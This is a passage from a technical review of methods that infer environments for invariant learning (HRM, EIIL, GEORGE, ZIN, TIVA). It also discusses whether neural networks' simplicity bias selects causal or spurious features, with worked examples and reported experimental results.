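Suppose a simplified version of HRM, which Liu and colleagues do not analyse, splits the data in the two-story table into two clusters, each with a fixed rule that assigns one label to each combination of shape and colour. Every combination occurs with both labels, so the two rules must disagree on every combination to account for all the data.

The quality of the fit then depends only on how unequally the data divide between the rules. If a share $p$ of the data follows one rule, the average cost of recording which cluster an example belongs to is its entropy, in bits:

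$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Dividing the images by whether colour matches the label gives shares of 0.85 and 0.15 and an entropy of 0.61 bits. Dividing them by whether shape matches the label gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. No rule predicts the label correctly more often than the one that follows colour, so the colour division fits best.

EIIL makes the same division when its reference model relies on colour. Shape looks stable across the two clusters, so the second step selects it. The next round clusters on colour alone and finds the same division, so nothing changes. Selecting shape is correct in story A, but in story B the cause is colour, which the method has discarded.

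The loop could also have settled on the opposite answer. If the first round had clustered on shape alone, colour would have looked stable, and the method would have selected it. Clustering on the remaining feature, shape, would then have led the method to select colour again. Agreement between the steps therefore doesn't show that the selected feature is causal. The outcome depends on the first round, which tends to discard whichever feature predicts the label better.

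This example depends on the clusters having fixed rules. If each cluster could instead assign probabilities to the labels, a single cluster with the correct probabilities would have a loss of 0.51 bits, lower than either division. Any pair of clusters whose probabilities averaged to the same values would fit equally well, so the data would not determine a division. HRM's predictors are closer to fixed rules, because each gives one value with a fixed amount of noise.

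The two clusters here also meet the label-balance condition of Chen and colleagues, who point out that HRM's clusters are not guaranteed to meet it.

### What the heterogeneity assumption requires

Liu and colleagues make the difference between environments precise with an assumption about how much the stable features $\Phi$ add to the unstable ones $\Psi$. For every pair of different environments $i$ and $j$, they require

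$$I^c_{i,j}(Y;\Phi \mid \Psi) \;\geq\; \max\{I_i(Y;\Phi \mid \Psi),\; I_j(Y;\Phi \mid \Psi)\}$$

The right-hand side measures how much adding the stable features $\Phi$ improves prediction within each environment. The left-hand side measures the improvement when predictors trained in environment $j$ are used in environment $i$. The assumption is that the stable features improve prediction at least as much across environments as within them. Under this assumption, the environments differ more clearly when the clustering leaves out the stable features, which is why the data are re-clustered on the remaining features.

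The condition is strict enough that story A meets it in only one direction. Adding shape to colour is worth 0.12 bits in the environment where colour matches 80% of labels, and 0.07 bits where it matches 90%. Shape is worth 0.13 bits to predictors trained in the 90% environment and used in the 80% one, which is enough. In the other direction it is worth only 0.08 bits, less than the required 0.12. Story B also meets the condition in only one direction, so the condition does not help to choose between the stories. Nobody can check it on pooled data either, because it depends on environments that were not recorded.

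### When the effect of a cause varies

Clustering can also discard a cause when the data contain real subpopulations, because the cause may act differently in each. *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma*, for example, reports a lung cancer trial that compared the drug gefitinib with chemotherapy. Among the 176 patients whose tumours lacked an EGFR mutation, the rate of progression or death was 2.85 times as high with gefitinib as with chemotherapy.

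The response rates show how completely the effect reversed. *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients*, a review that covers the same trial, gives them for both groups:

| Tumour | Gefitinib | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| With the mutation | 71.2% | 47.3% |
| Without the mutation | 1.1% | 23.5% |

Suppose a dataset records the treatment but not the mutation. If clustering recovered the two kinds of tumour, gefitinib would predict a better response in one cluster and a worse one in the other. HRM would penalise treatment as unstable, even though treatment directly affects the response. It could instead keep a non-causal variable that has the same weak relation to the response in both clusters. Recording the mutation would solve the problem, because the response has a stable relation to treatment and mutation together.

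*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (Christiansen and Peters, 2018) develops a way to keep such causes when a hidden variable has only a few possible values. In one of its examples, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of its cause in one hidden state and by 2 in the other. The paper's condition, "h-invariance", allows the relation to differ between hidden states but requires the same set of relations in every environment, though the share of examples in each state may change.

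The method fits a mixture of regressions in each recorded environment and tests whether the regressions agree across environments. A feature's slopes therefore count against it only if they change from one environment to another, whereas in HRM two different slopes within the pooled data are enough.

This approach needs environment labels and a limit on the hidden variable. Christiansen and Peters prove that without such a limit, every set of features satisfies the basic condition, because each example could have its own hidden state. The method would then report no features, because, like invariant causal prediction, it reports only those common to every set that satisfies the condition.

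### Clustering images

HRM's third step isolates the unstable variables by removing the stable ones, so it requires the two to be separate. Images do not meet this requirement, because the same pixels carry both shape and colour. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) therefore runs the loop on features derived from a neural network.

One method describes each example by how much a small change in each network parameter would alter the network's output. A wide network close to its initial parameters behaves approximately like a linear regression on these values, called neural tangent features. The method reduces the features to a few main components and looks for a direction whose relation to the label is stable across clusters. It then subtracts each example's component along that direction and clusters on what remains. The stable direction also guides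 the training of the network itself.

A simulation shows why the change was necessary. Mixing the original variables with a random rotation raised HRM's average test error from 3.90 to 4.80. The kernel version's error was 3.66 without the rotation and 3.38 with it, while ERM's was above 5 in both cases.

On a version of Colored MNIST with 20% label noise, where an ideal shape-based model would score 80%, the kernel method reached 64.8% test accuracy without environment labels. IRM reached 46.8% with the true environments, HRM 28.2%, and ERM 10.6%. The loop was again essential, because one round of the kernel method gave only 29.6%. ERM's training accuracy of 84.5% suggests that colour predicted the labels better than shape did in training, as in story A.

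In another classification test, the researchers deliberately gave the spurious features a similar advantage by making the noise variance of the stable features ten times as high (3.0 against 0.3). The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% and 80% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test cases. The kernel method reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for ERM. Its accuracy stayed between 66.8% and 69.8% with three, four or five clusters instead of the correct two. The method did well here, where the spurious feature was the stronger predictor, but these results do not show how it performs when the stable feature is stronger.

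### Clusters within each class

Clustering can also help a model perform more evenly across hidden groups, without any attempt to find stable features. GEORGE, a method that Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, propose, has three steps:

1. Train an ERM network on the ordinary class labels.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the features in the network's last hidden layer.
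3. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

Clustering assumes that the hidden groups occupy different regions of the network's feature space. Sohoni and colleagues give a partial justification. If two groups within a class had identical feature distributions, the network would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy implies that the groups are separable to some degree, though a clustering algorithm may still fail to find them. Their theorem makes the stronger assumption that each group follows its own normal distribution in a feature space that the learner can recover. Under that assumption, the excess worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate as with the true group labels.

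In the two-story table, whether group DRO favours shape or colour depends on which feature separates the clusters. If colour separates them within each label, a model that follows colour gets two of the four clusters entirely wrong, while a model that follows shape is right 75% of the time in each, so group DRO favours shape. If shape separates them, group DRO favours colour, which is right 85% of the time in each cluster. An ERM network that relies on colour will probably separate the images by colour, so GEORGE would favour shape in both stories.

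On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. The clusters were far from pure. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, and they made up at least 19% of that cluster. Since they were only 5% of all waterbirds, GEORGE still gave them much more weight than ordinary training does.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, well below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups. Sohoni and colleagues closed most of this gap by clustering features from a network pretrained on other images. These features separated the groups better, raising the purity threshold for the cluster of blond men from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. On the other datasets, however, the pretrained features gave worse results than the ERM network's own features.

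Clustering can find a group without making it possible to improve performance on it. In a collection of skin images, 48% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, which made them easy to classify. Clustering separated the images with patches from those without, and in 70% of runs it also isolated benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The ERM model scored 0.957 overall (1 means that it ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one), but only 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. GEORGE scored 0.876 on this comparison and group DRO with the true groups scored 0.875, so even perfect clusters would probably not have helped.

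## Can extra variables replace environment labels?

A dataset that doesn't record which environment each example came from often contains other information, such as the date or location of a photograph. A variable of this kind is called a side variable when a method uses it to split the data rather than to predict the label. A side variable can replace environment labels under two conditions, but judging whether they hold takes some knowledge of how the data were produced.

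### Learning the split

Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, that learns to split the data using a side variable $Z$. A function $\rho$ takes each example's value of $Z$ and gives the example a share in each of $K$ environments. As in IRM, the predictor consists of a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$, but each environment also has its own classifier $w_k$. The objective is

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w,\Phi) - R_k(w_k,\Phi)\big]$$

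Here $R$ is the average loss over all the data, and $R_k$ is the part from environment $k$, with each example weighted by its share. The sum is the invariance penalty. It is positive if a classifier fitted to one environment does better there than the shared classifier, which means the features relate to the label differently in that environment. The split maximises this penalty while the predictor minimises the total.

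The two-story table shows what a side variable adds. Suppose all the examples from one environment date from January and all those from the other date from February, and ZIN uses the month as its side variable. With losses in bits and $\lambda = 30$, the possible choices of features have these scores:

| Features used | Loss, both stories | Penalty, story A | Total, story A | Penalty, story B | Total, story B |
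|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shape | 0.811 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.0097 | 1.10 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 0.0144 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.511 | 0.0123 | 0.88 | 0.0056 | 0.68 |

The losses are the same in both stories, so ERM would use both features either way. The penalties differ, and ZIN correctly selects shape in story A and colour in story B. The penalties are small, so $\lambda$ has to be above about 24 for ZIN to select shape in story A.

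In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the penalty with IRM's gradient penalty. They first learned the split while training an ordinary ERM model, then froze the split and trained the final predictor. The split therefore depends on what ERM learns, as in EIIL, but it can use only the side variable. If the side variable is well chosen, no split based on it can make the causal features look unstable.

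### The two conditions

Write $X_v$ for the causal features, $X_s^k$ for a single spurious feature, and $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once $X$ is known. ZIN needs a side variable that meets two conditions:

- **Preservation:** once the causal features are known, the side variable adds nothing about the label. For every split $\rho$,

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

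- **Exposure:** for every spurious feature, some split changes its relation to the label. There are a split $\rho$ and a constant $C > 0$ such that

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C$$

Lin and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, the objective is then lowest for exactly the causal features. They also assume that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding a feature does not make an existing penalty vanish.

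Both conditions are also necessary. If preservation fails, some split makes the causal features look unstable, and a large enough $\lambda$ leads ZIN to drop at least some of them. If exposure fails, a spurious feature improves the predictions without ever incurring a penalty, so ZIN keeps it.

The proof covers selecting features from a list, and Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures of features. They have no guarantee for general nonlinear networks. A network that can combine features also needs a stronger exposure condition, similar to that of Zhou and colleagues, which covers every spurious combination.

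### Why the label cannot define the split

The training examples themselves cannot serve as the side variable because they can violate preservation. If $\rho$ may depend on the label, it can put all examples with label 1 in one environment and the rest in the other. The environment then determines the label, so $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z))$ is zero and even the true causes appear unstable.

An example's index, its position in the dataset, has the same problem. The index identifies the example and therefore its label, so a method that can assign each example freely to an environment can reproduce any split based on labels. In story A, EIIL splits the images by whether shape matches the label when its reference model relies on shape. This split gives shape a penalty of 0.81 bits, over 50 times the penalty that the month gives colour.

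Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on simulated data from a square map. The causal feature was right 80% of the time everywhere, while the spurious feature's reliability changed along only one of the map's two coordinates. They gave ZIN different side variables and measured its accuracy in the worst of four test conditions:

| Side variable | Preservation | Exposure | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
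| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | Yes | Yes | 77.2% |
| The other coordinate | Yes | No | 16.8% |
| The model's inputs | No | Yes | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | No | Yes | 58.9% |

With the irrelevant coordinate, ZIN did no better than ERM (16.6%). The inputs fail as a side variable because they include the spurious feature, which is an effect of the label and so carries information about the label that its cause does not. IRM with the four quarters of the map as environments reached 70.0%, less than ZIN did with a good side variable. Two pairs of quarters were duplicates, and ZIN merged them.

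### House prices, smiles and land cover

Nobody can check the conditions as directly on real data. Lin and colleagues first predicted house prices, training on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and testing on those built from 1950 to 2000. They normalised prices within each construction year and used that year as the side variable. ZIN's worst test error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM, 0.57 for HRM and 0.68 for IRM with decades as environments. The decades were a guess at the right environments, so a learned split could improve on them.

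The second task was to detect smiles in CelebA photographs, with gender as the misleading clue. The side variables came from seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one of them, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven, but stayed below IRM's 75.0%. The improvement fits the exposure condition, since several weak clues to gender can together separate the photographs into groups in which the link between gender and smiling differs.

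But high cheekbones are a questionable choice of side variable. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) notes that people are more likely to be seen as having high cheekbones when they smile, and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) groups the two annotations as related to expression. The side variable is then partly an effect of the label. This does little harm if the visible expression almost completely determines whether a face is labelled as smiling, because the side variable can add little information. With noisier labels, it could make the right features look unstable.

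The third task was land-cover classification, with Africa as the test region. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the side variable and 62.5% with climate. ERM scored 58.3% and EIIL 64.8%, so ZIN's advantage over EIIL was small even with location. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate because climate helps to predict land cover, which violates preservation. Giving ERM the climate variables as inputs did raise its accuracy outside Africa from 75.9% to 76.6%, but it lowered accuracy in Africa to 54.8%. Location also predicts land cover, so the explanation holds only if location adds less than climate does once the satellite data are known.

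### TIVA: looking for variables independent of the label

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to find the side variable automatically. Preservation is hard to check because it refers to the unknown causal features, so their method, TIVA, looks among the inputs for features $u(X)$ that are independent of the label. One can estimate this independence from the training data. TIVA then uses these features to split the data as ZIN does.

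The step from one kind of independence to the other is

$$Y \perp u(X) \quad \Rightarrow \quad Y \perp u(X) \mid X_v$$

and it relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Under faithfulness, causal effects never cancel exactly, so any effect of the label, direct or indirect, must be statistically related to it. A variable that is independent of the label therefore cannot be one of its effects. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, every variable that is not an effect of the label is independent of it once the direct causes are known, which gives preservation.

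TIVA does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it assumes both that faithfulness holds and that the inputs include a suitable variable. That variable must also expose every spurious feature. Random noise, for example, is independent of the label but useless for splitting the data. When Tan and colleagues replaced the time variable with noise in a simulation, TIVA's worst accuracy was 55.0%, close to ERM's 57.3%.

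One version of TIVA selects from a list the features that do not help to predict the label. The other trains a network to compute features from which a second network cannot predict the label. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the network version beat ZIN on house prices and land cover but did worse on CelebA. The selection version failed on CelebA, with a worst accuracy of 45.7%, perhaps because no single feature of the image network was both independent of the label and informative about gender.

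### When effects cancel

A small example shows what can happen without faithfulness. Let $X$ and $e$ be independent standard normal variables, and let

$$Y = X + e, \qquad Z = Y - 2X + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is normal and independent of both. $X$ causes the label $Y$, and both of them affect $Z$. Substituting for $Y$ gives $Z = e - X + \text{noise}$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z) = \operatorname{Var}(e) - \operatorname{Var}(X) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

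For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so $Z$ passes TIVA's test. Given $X$, however, $Y$ and $Z$ both vary with $e$ and are no longer independent, which violates preservation. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and a method splits the data by whether $Z$ is positive. Among examples with $X = 0$, the average label is 0.56 in one half and −0.56 in the other. The split makes $X$ look unstable even though the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is the same everywhere.

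In a small dataset, near-cancellation can cause the same trouble as exact cancellation. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, does not rule this out. If the coefficient were −1.9 instead of −2, the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$ would be only 0.04, and a conventional test at the 5% level would need about 2,200 examples for an even chance of detecting it.

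A more serious problem arises when a network can combine features. Suppose the inputs are the cause $X$ and an effect $W = Y + \text{noise}$. Each is correlated with the label, so neither passes the test alone, and the graph $X \to Y \to W$ is faithful. But the combination $W - 2X$ is the variable $Z$ above. A network trained to find features independent of the label could learn this combination without any coincidence in nature. Tan and colleagues' proof treats $u(X)$ as a set of variables in the causal graph, which fits the version that selects features but not the version that learns combinations of them.

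The house-price task may contain a similar cancellation. Normalising prices within each year makes the year roughly unrelated to the normalised price. But if newer houses tend to be larger, a medium-sized house would be relatively expensive for 1910 and relatively cheap for 1945, so the year would help predict the normalised price once the size was known. Preservation would then fail unless the model also used the year as a causal feature. ZIN and TIVA both did well on this task, so any such effect was probably modest.

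### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons do not settle whether ZIN or TIVA is better. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) and *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) both test new methods against ZIN and TIVA. The table compares their results with those of Tan and colleagues (2023), which are for the network version of TIVA. It gives accuracy for CelebA and land cover, and error for house prices, in the worst or least familiar test condition.

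| Task | Method | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ZIN | 67.3% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| CelebA | TIVA | 60.3% | 72.8% | 59.4% |
| House prices (error) | ZIN | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| House prices (error) | TIVA | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Land cover | ZIN | 66.1% | 64.7% | 62.3% |
| Land cover | TIVA | 68.3% | 53.5% | 52.6% |

The ranking of the two methods changes at least once on every task. This may be partly because the 2025 study gave TIVA the side variables it is meant to work without. EIIL's results varied even more. Its worst accuracy on CelebA was 72.4% in the 2025 study but about 50% in the other two. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence about which assumption suits a task.

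In a more informative experiment from the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether the side variable contributes anything. They shuffled it among the examples and retrained a variant of IRM with inferred environments. Shuffling the year of construction in the house-price data raised the worst error from 0.57 to 0.86, so the variable had been useful.

On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, worst-group accuracy was 80.9% with or without shuffling. Even before shuffling, the inferred environments were almost unrelated to the real groups, which were defined by race and sex. Supplying the real groups did not help this method either, so a good score on this task is no evidence that the side variable had identified useful environments. Shuffling takes little effort and would be a sensible control for any method of this kind.

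### Choosing a side variable

Lin and colleagues advise using as many side variables as possible, provided that each is connected to the other variables in the causal graph and that any connection to the label is blocked once the causal features are known. What matters is how the side variable is connected to the label:

| Connection | Example | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| It affects a cause of the label | The mix of digits changes from month to month | Holds |
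| It affects only a spurious feature | The way digits are coloured changes from month to month | Holds |
| It affects the label directly | A hospital changes its diagnostic criteria from one year to the next | Fails |
| It is an effect of the label | A record lists the treatment given after a diagnosis | Fails |
| It is an effect of a spurious feature that the label causes | A side variable measures the colour of a digit | Fails |

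TIVA would reject the month in the first row, because a change in the mix of digits also changes how common each label is. ZIN could use the month, but only if it also exposed the spurious features.

The last row resembles Wang and colleagues' 2025 test on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digit labels. They used the average colour of each image as the side variable, and ZIN reached 95.0% accuracy. This can work when the digit's shape almost completely determines the label. In the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, colour adds 0.30 bits of information about the label once shape is known, so splitting the data by colour would make shape look like an unstable predictor.

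Researchers can partly check preservation from data. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates how much information the environments give about the label and subtracts how much they give about an ERM model's predictions. The difference was within 0.003 of zero on three of four datasets, which suggests that the environments were related to the label only through the inputs. Preservation is a stricter condition because it concerns the causal features alone. A split based on a spurious input gives no information about the label beyond the full set of inputs, but it can still violate preservation.

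The user therefore needs to know what determined the side variable's values, though not necessarily which features are causal. Suppose a hospital has an old scanner and a new one, and a model diagnoses a disease from the scans. If staff assign patients to whichever scanner is free, the scanner affects the images but not the diagnoses, and it is a good side variable. If doctors send the patients they are most worried about to the new scanner, the choice of scanner may reflect symptoms that do not appear in the images. It would then predict the diagnosis even after the model had used every causal feature in the scan. The staff who assign the patients are more likely to know which is true than anyone who has only the images and diagnoses.

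## Does a preference for simple rules pick the right feature?

A well-known reply to the impossibility results is that neural networks already have the assumption they need. Real data tend to follow simple patterns, and networks tend to learn simple functions (their "simplicity bias"). Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this case in detail in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The argument explains a good deal about why networks succeed on familiar data, but much less about which features will remain predictive when the distribution changes.

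### The structured-world reply

Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by 10 bits or more. The no-free-lunch theorem weights every possible labelling equally, so nearly all the labellings it averages over are random noise.

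Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and data tables, and in most cases the compressed labels and the network together were much shorter than the original list.

They also found that networks favour simple patterns outside the domains they were designed for. They turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small image networks on them. The networks generalised well, even though they are built for pictures, in which neighbouring pixels are related. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random parameters, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would.

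A bound connects simplicity to generalisation. For a rule $h$ with a shortest program of about $K(h)$ bits, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training examples,

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the error rate in training and $R$ the expected error rate. With 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$, the two differ by at most 6 percentage points for a 1,000-bit rule and 19 points for a 10,000-bit rule. A network can therefore have more parameters than there are examples and still generalise, provided that it settles on a rule with a short description.

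### Why the simple feature need not be the causal one

The bound compares the training error with the expected error on the same distribution. In the two-story table, it holds equally for the rule that follows colour and the rule that follows shape. It does not cover the test data, where the match rate of one feature has changed. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner finds hard from out-of-distribution samples on which a trained model fails, and their argument is about the former.

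Simplicity could still be used to choose between rules that fit the training data equally well, but it may favour the wrong one. A program that detects whether an image is red or green needs a line or two, while one that recognises handwritten digits needs many more. A preference for short programs therefore favours colour both in Colored MNIST, where colour is spurious, and in the version with the roles reversed, where colour is the cause. Program length measures the simplicity of the rule that leads from the pixels to the label, while the process that produced the label may be equally simple in both cases.

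More data can sometimes overcome a preference for simple rules. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as compression in two parts, a description of the rule and a description of the labels given the rule. Suppose that shape determines a two-valued label completely, colour matches it in 99% of cases, and the shape rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe. Correcting the colour rule's mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 124,000 examples. If colour always matched the label, the colour rule would have no mistakes to correct, and its total description would remain shorter with any amount of data.

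### Which features do networks learn?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the preference is. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so the boundary needed only one piece. In another, the classes alternated across five ranges of values, so the boundary needed four.

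Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect on how the network ranked the examples, while shuffling the simple one made the ranking no better than chance. This held even with 249 complex features.

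The group found the same with images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Four standard image networks classified them perfectly using only the digits. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy, so a network could learn to tell the cars from the trucks.

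Relying on the simple feature can lower accuracy even when the distribution doesn't change. In another dataset, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using only the simple feature, but 100% using any one of the complex features. Networks of six sizes used only the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on data from the training distribution. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the complex features and scored 100%.

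These experiments use artificial features at opposite extremes. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gradually varied a feature's "predictivity", which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its "availability", which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

In Hermann and colleagues' main experiment, each example had two hidden features. The sign of the core feature matched the label in 90% of cases, and the sign of the shortcut feature matched it in 90% or fewer. Each feature shifted a 100-number input along its own random direction. Multiplying the shortcut's shift by a constant made the shortcut easier to detect but no more informative. Because an ideal classifier would also make some use of the shortcut, they defined "shortcut bias" as how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did, on a scale from −1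 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. One network that did so had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Networks without nonlinear units had little bias, which suggests that the preference comes with the flexibility that makes neural networks useful.

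A simplified theory supports this. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ its average distance from zero within a class, which grows with predictivity. Under this theory, a wide network with one layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$. If the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The result relies on several approximations and indicates which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much.

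In images, size had a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and an ordinary image network relied too much on the larger object. When they made the background in Waterbirds more predictive of the label, the network's use of the background rose faster than an ideal classifier's would have. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

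*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) shows that a feature's availability and its correlation with the label are harder to separate in practice. By the paper's measure, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label rose. The measure can also miss a second shortcut that a network learns later than the first.

### What comes first in training

Timing matters as well as the final choice. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) examines a linear model with a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ that always matches the label and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that matches it with probability $\alpha$. The spurious feature dominates if

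$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

This happens because gradient descent, starting from zero, first moves the core and spurious weights in proportion to $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$. The factor $2\alpha-1$ arises because the spurious feature's mismatches with the label cancel some of its matches. If it matches in 95% of cases ($\alpha = 0.95$), as the background does in Waterbirds, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for both weights to move equally far in the first step.

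With the usual loss, this model would eventually stop favouring the spurious feature and rely almost entirely on the core feature, because only the core feature is always right. This fits the earlier finding that a partly trained reference model reveals spurious features better than a fully trained one. Flexible networks may not make this shift, because they can memorise the examples where the spurious feature fails.

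### Is the simplicity bias always useful?

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the bias itself by learning a new activation function for each task. An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit of a network applies to its input. Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to one such function, ReLU. In their method, an inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts that function to improve validation accuracy.

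Across more than 20 datasets, the results depended on the kind of task. In image classification, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When networks had to predict the class number as a quantity from the same images, the learned activation functions did clearly better than ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

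On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets. Learned activation functions helped most on 22 arithmetic-like tasks such as modular addition, where a single function learned for all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

ReLU's good record may partly reflect how researchers chose it. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers found today's standard designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) argues that even within image classification, how useful simplicity bias is depends on the type of task.

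In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of a digit and a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the class. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function using validation images in which only the digit was informative, and another using images in which only the photograph was. Each function shifted the network towards using the corresponding part, although the training data were the same.

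So a network's design can favour either feature, and in this case the validation images determined which one it favoured. The shift towards photographs was incomplete, and with enough training the network returned to relying mainly on the digits.

### Opposite assumptions about easy features

Some methods for robustness assume that the easily learned feature is the spurious one. Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, for instance, give extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more direct version, which trains a network, finds the main directions in its weights, and trains again with those directions blocked so that the next network has to learn something else.

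Other methods penalise complexity. Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with a mild preference for simple solutions. In one demonstration, they fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one when data were scarce and matched an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful.

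Either assumption can improve or worsen performance. Environment inference, for instance, did much better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST but much worse when the roles of shape and colour were reversed.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds a similar reversal for the preference for simple features. It adds a single spurious pixel to images of digits and compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learns the dominant feature first, with Muon, which learns features more evenly. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright and SGD concentrated on it. Only the pixel's brightness differed between the two cases, so a practitioner would have to know how visible the spurious feature is before choosing a procedure.

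### Learning several rules and choosing later

A learner can also postpone choosing between features. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis), a method by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), trains several predictors that all fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data from the new distribution. It then uses a few new labels to choose which predictor to keep. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, one predictor might classify by animal and another by background. Labelling one image of a cow in the desert would then be enough to choose between them.

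The predictors are "heads", separate output layers on one shared network. For heads $f_1, f_2, \dots$, DivDis minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(f_i)$$

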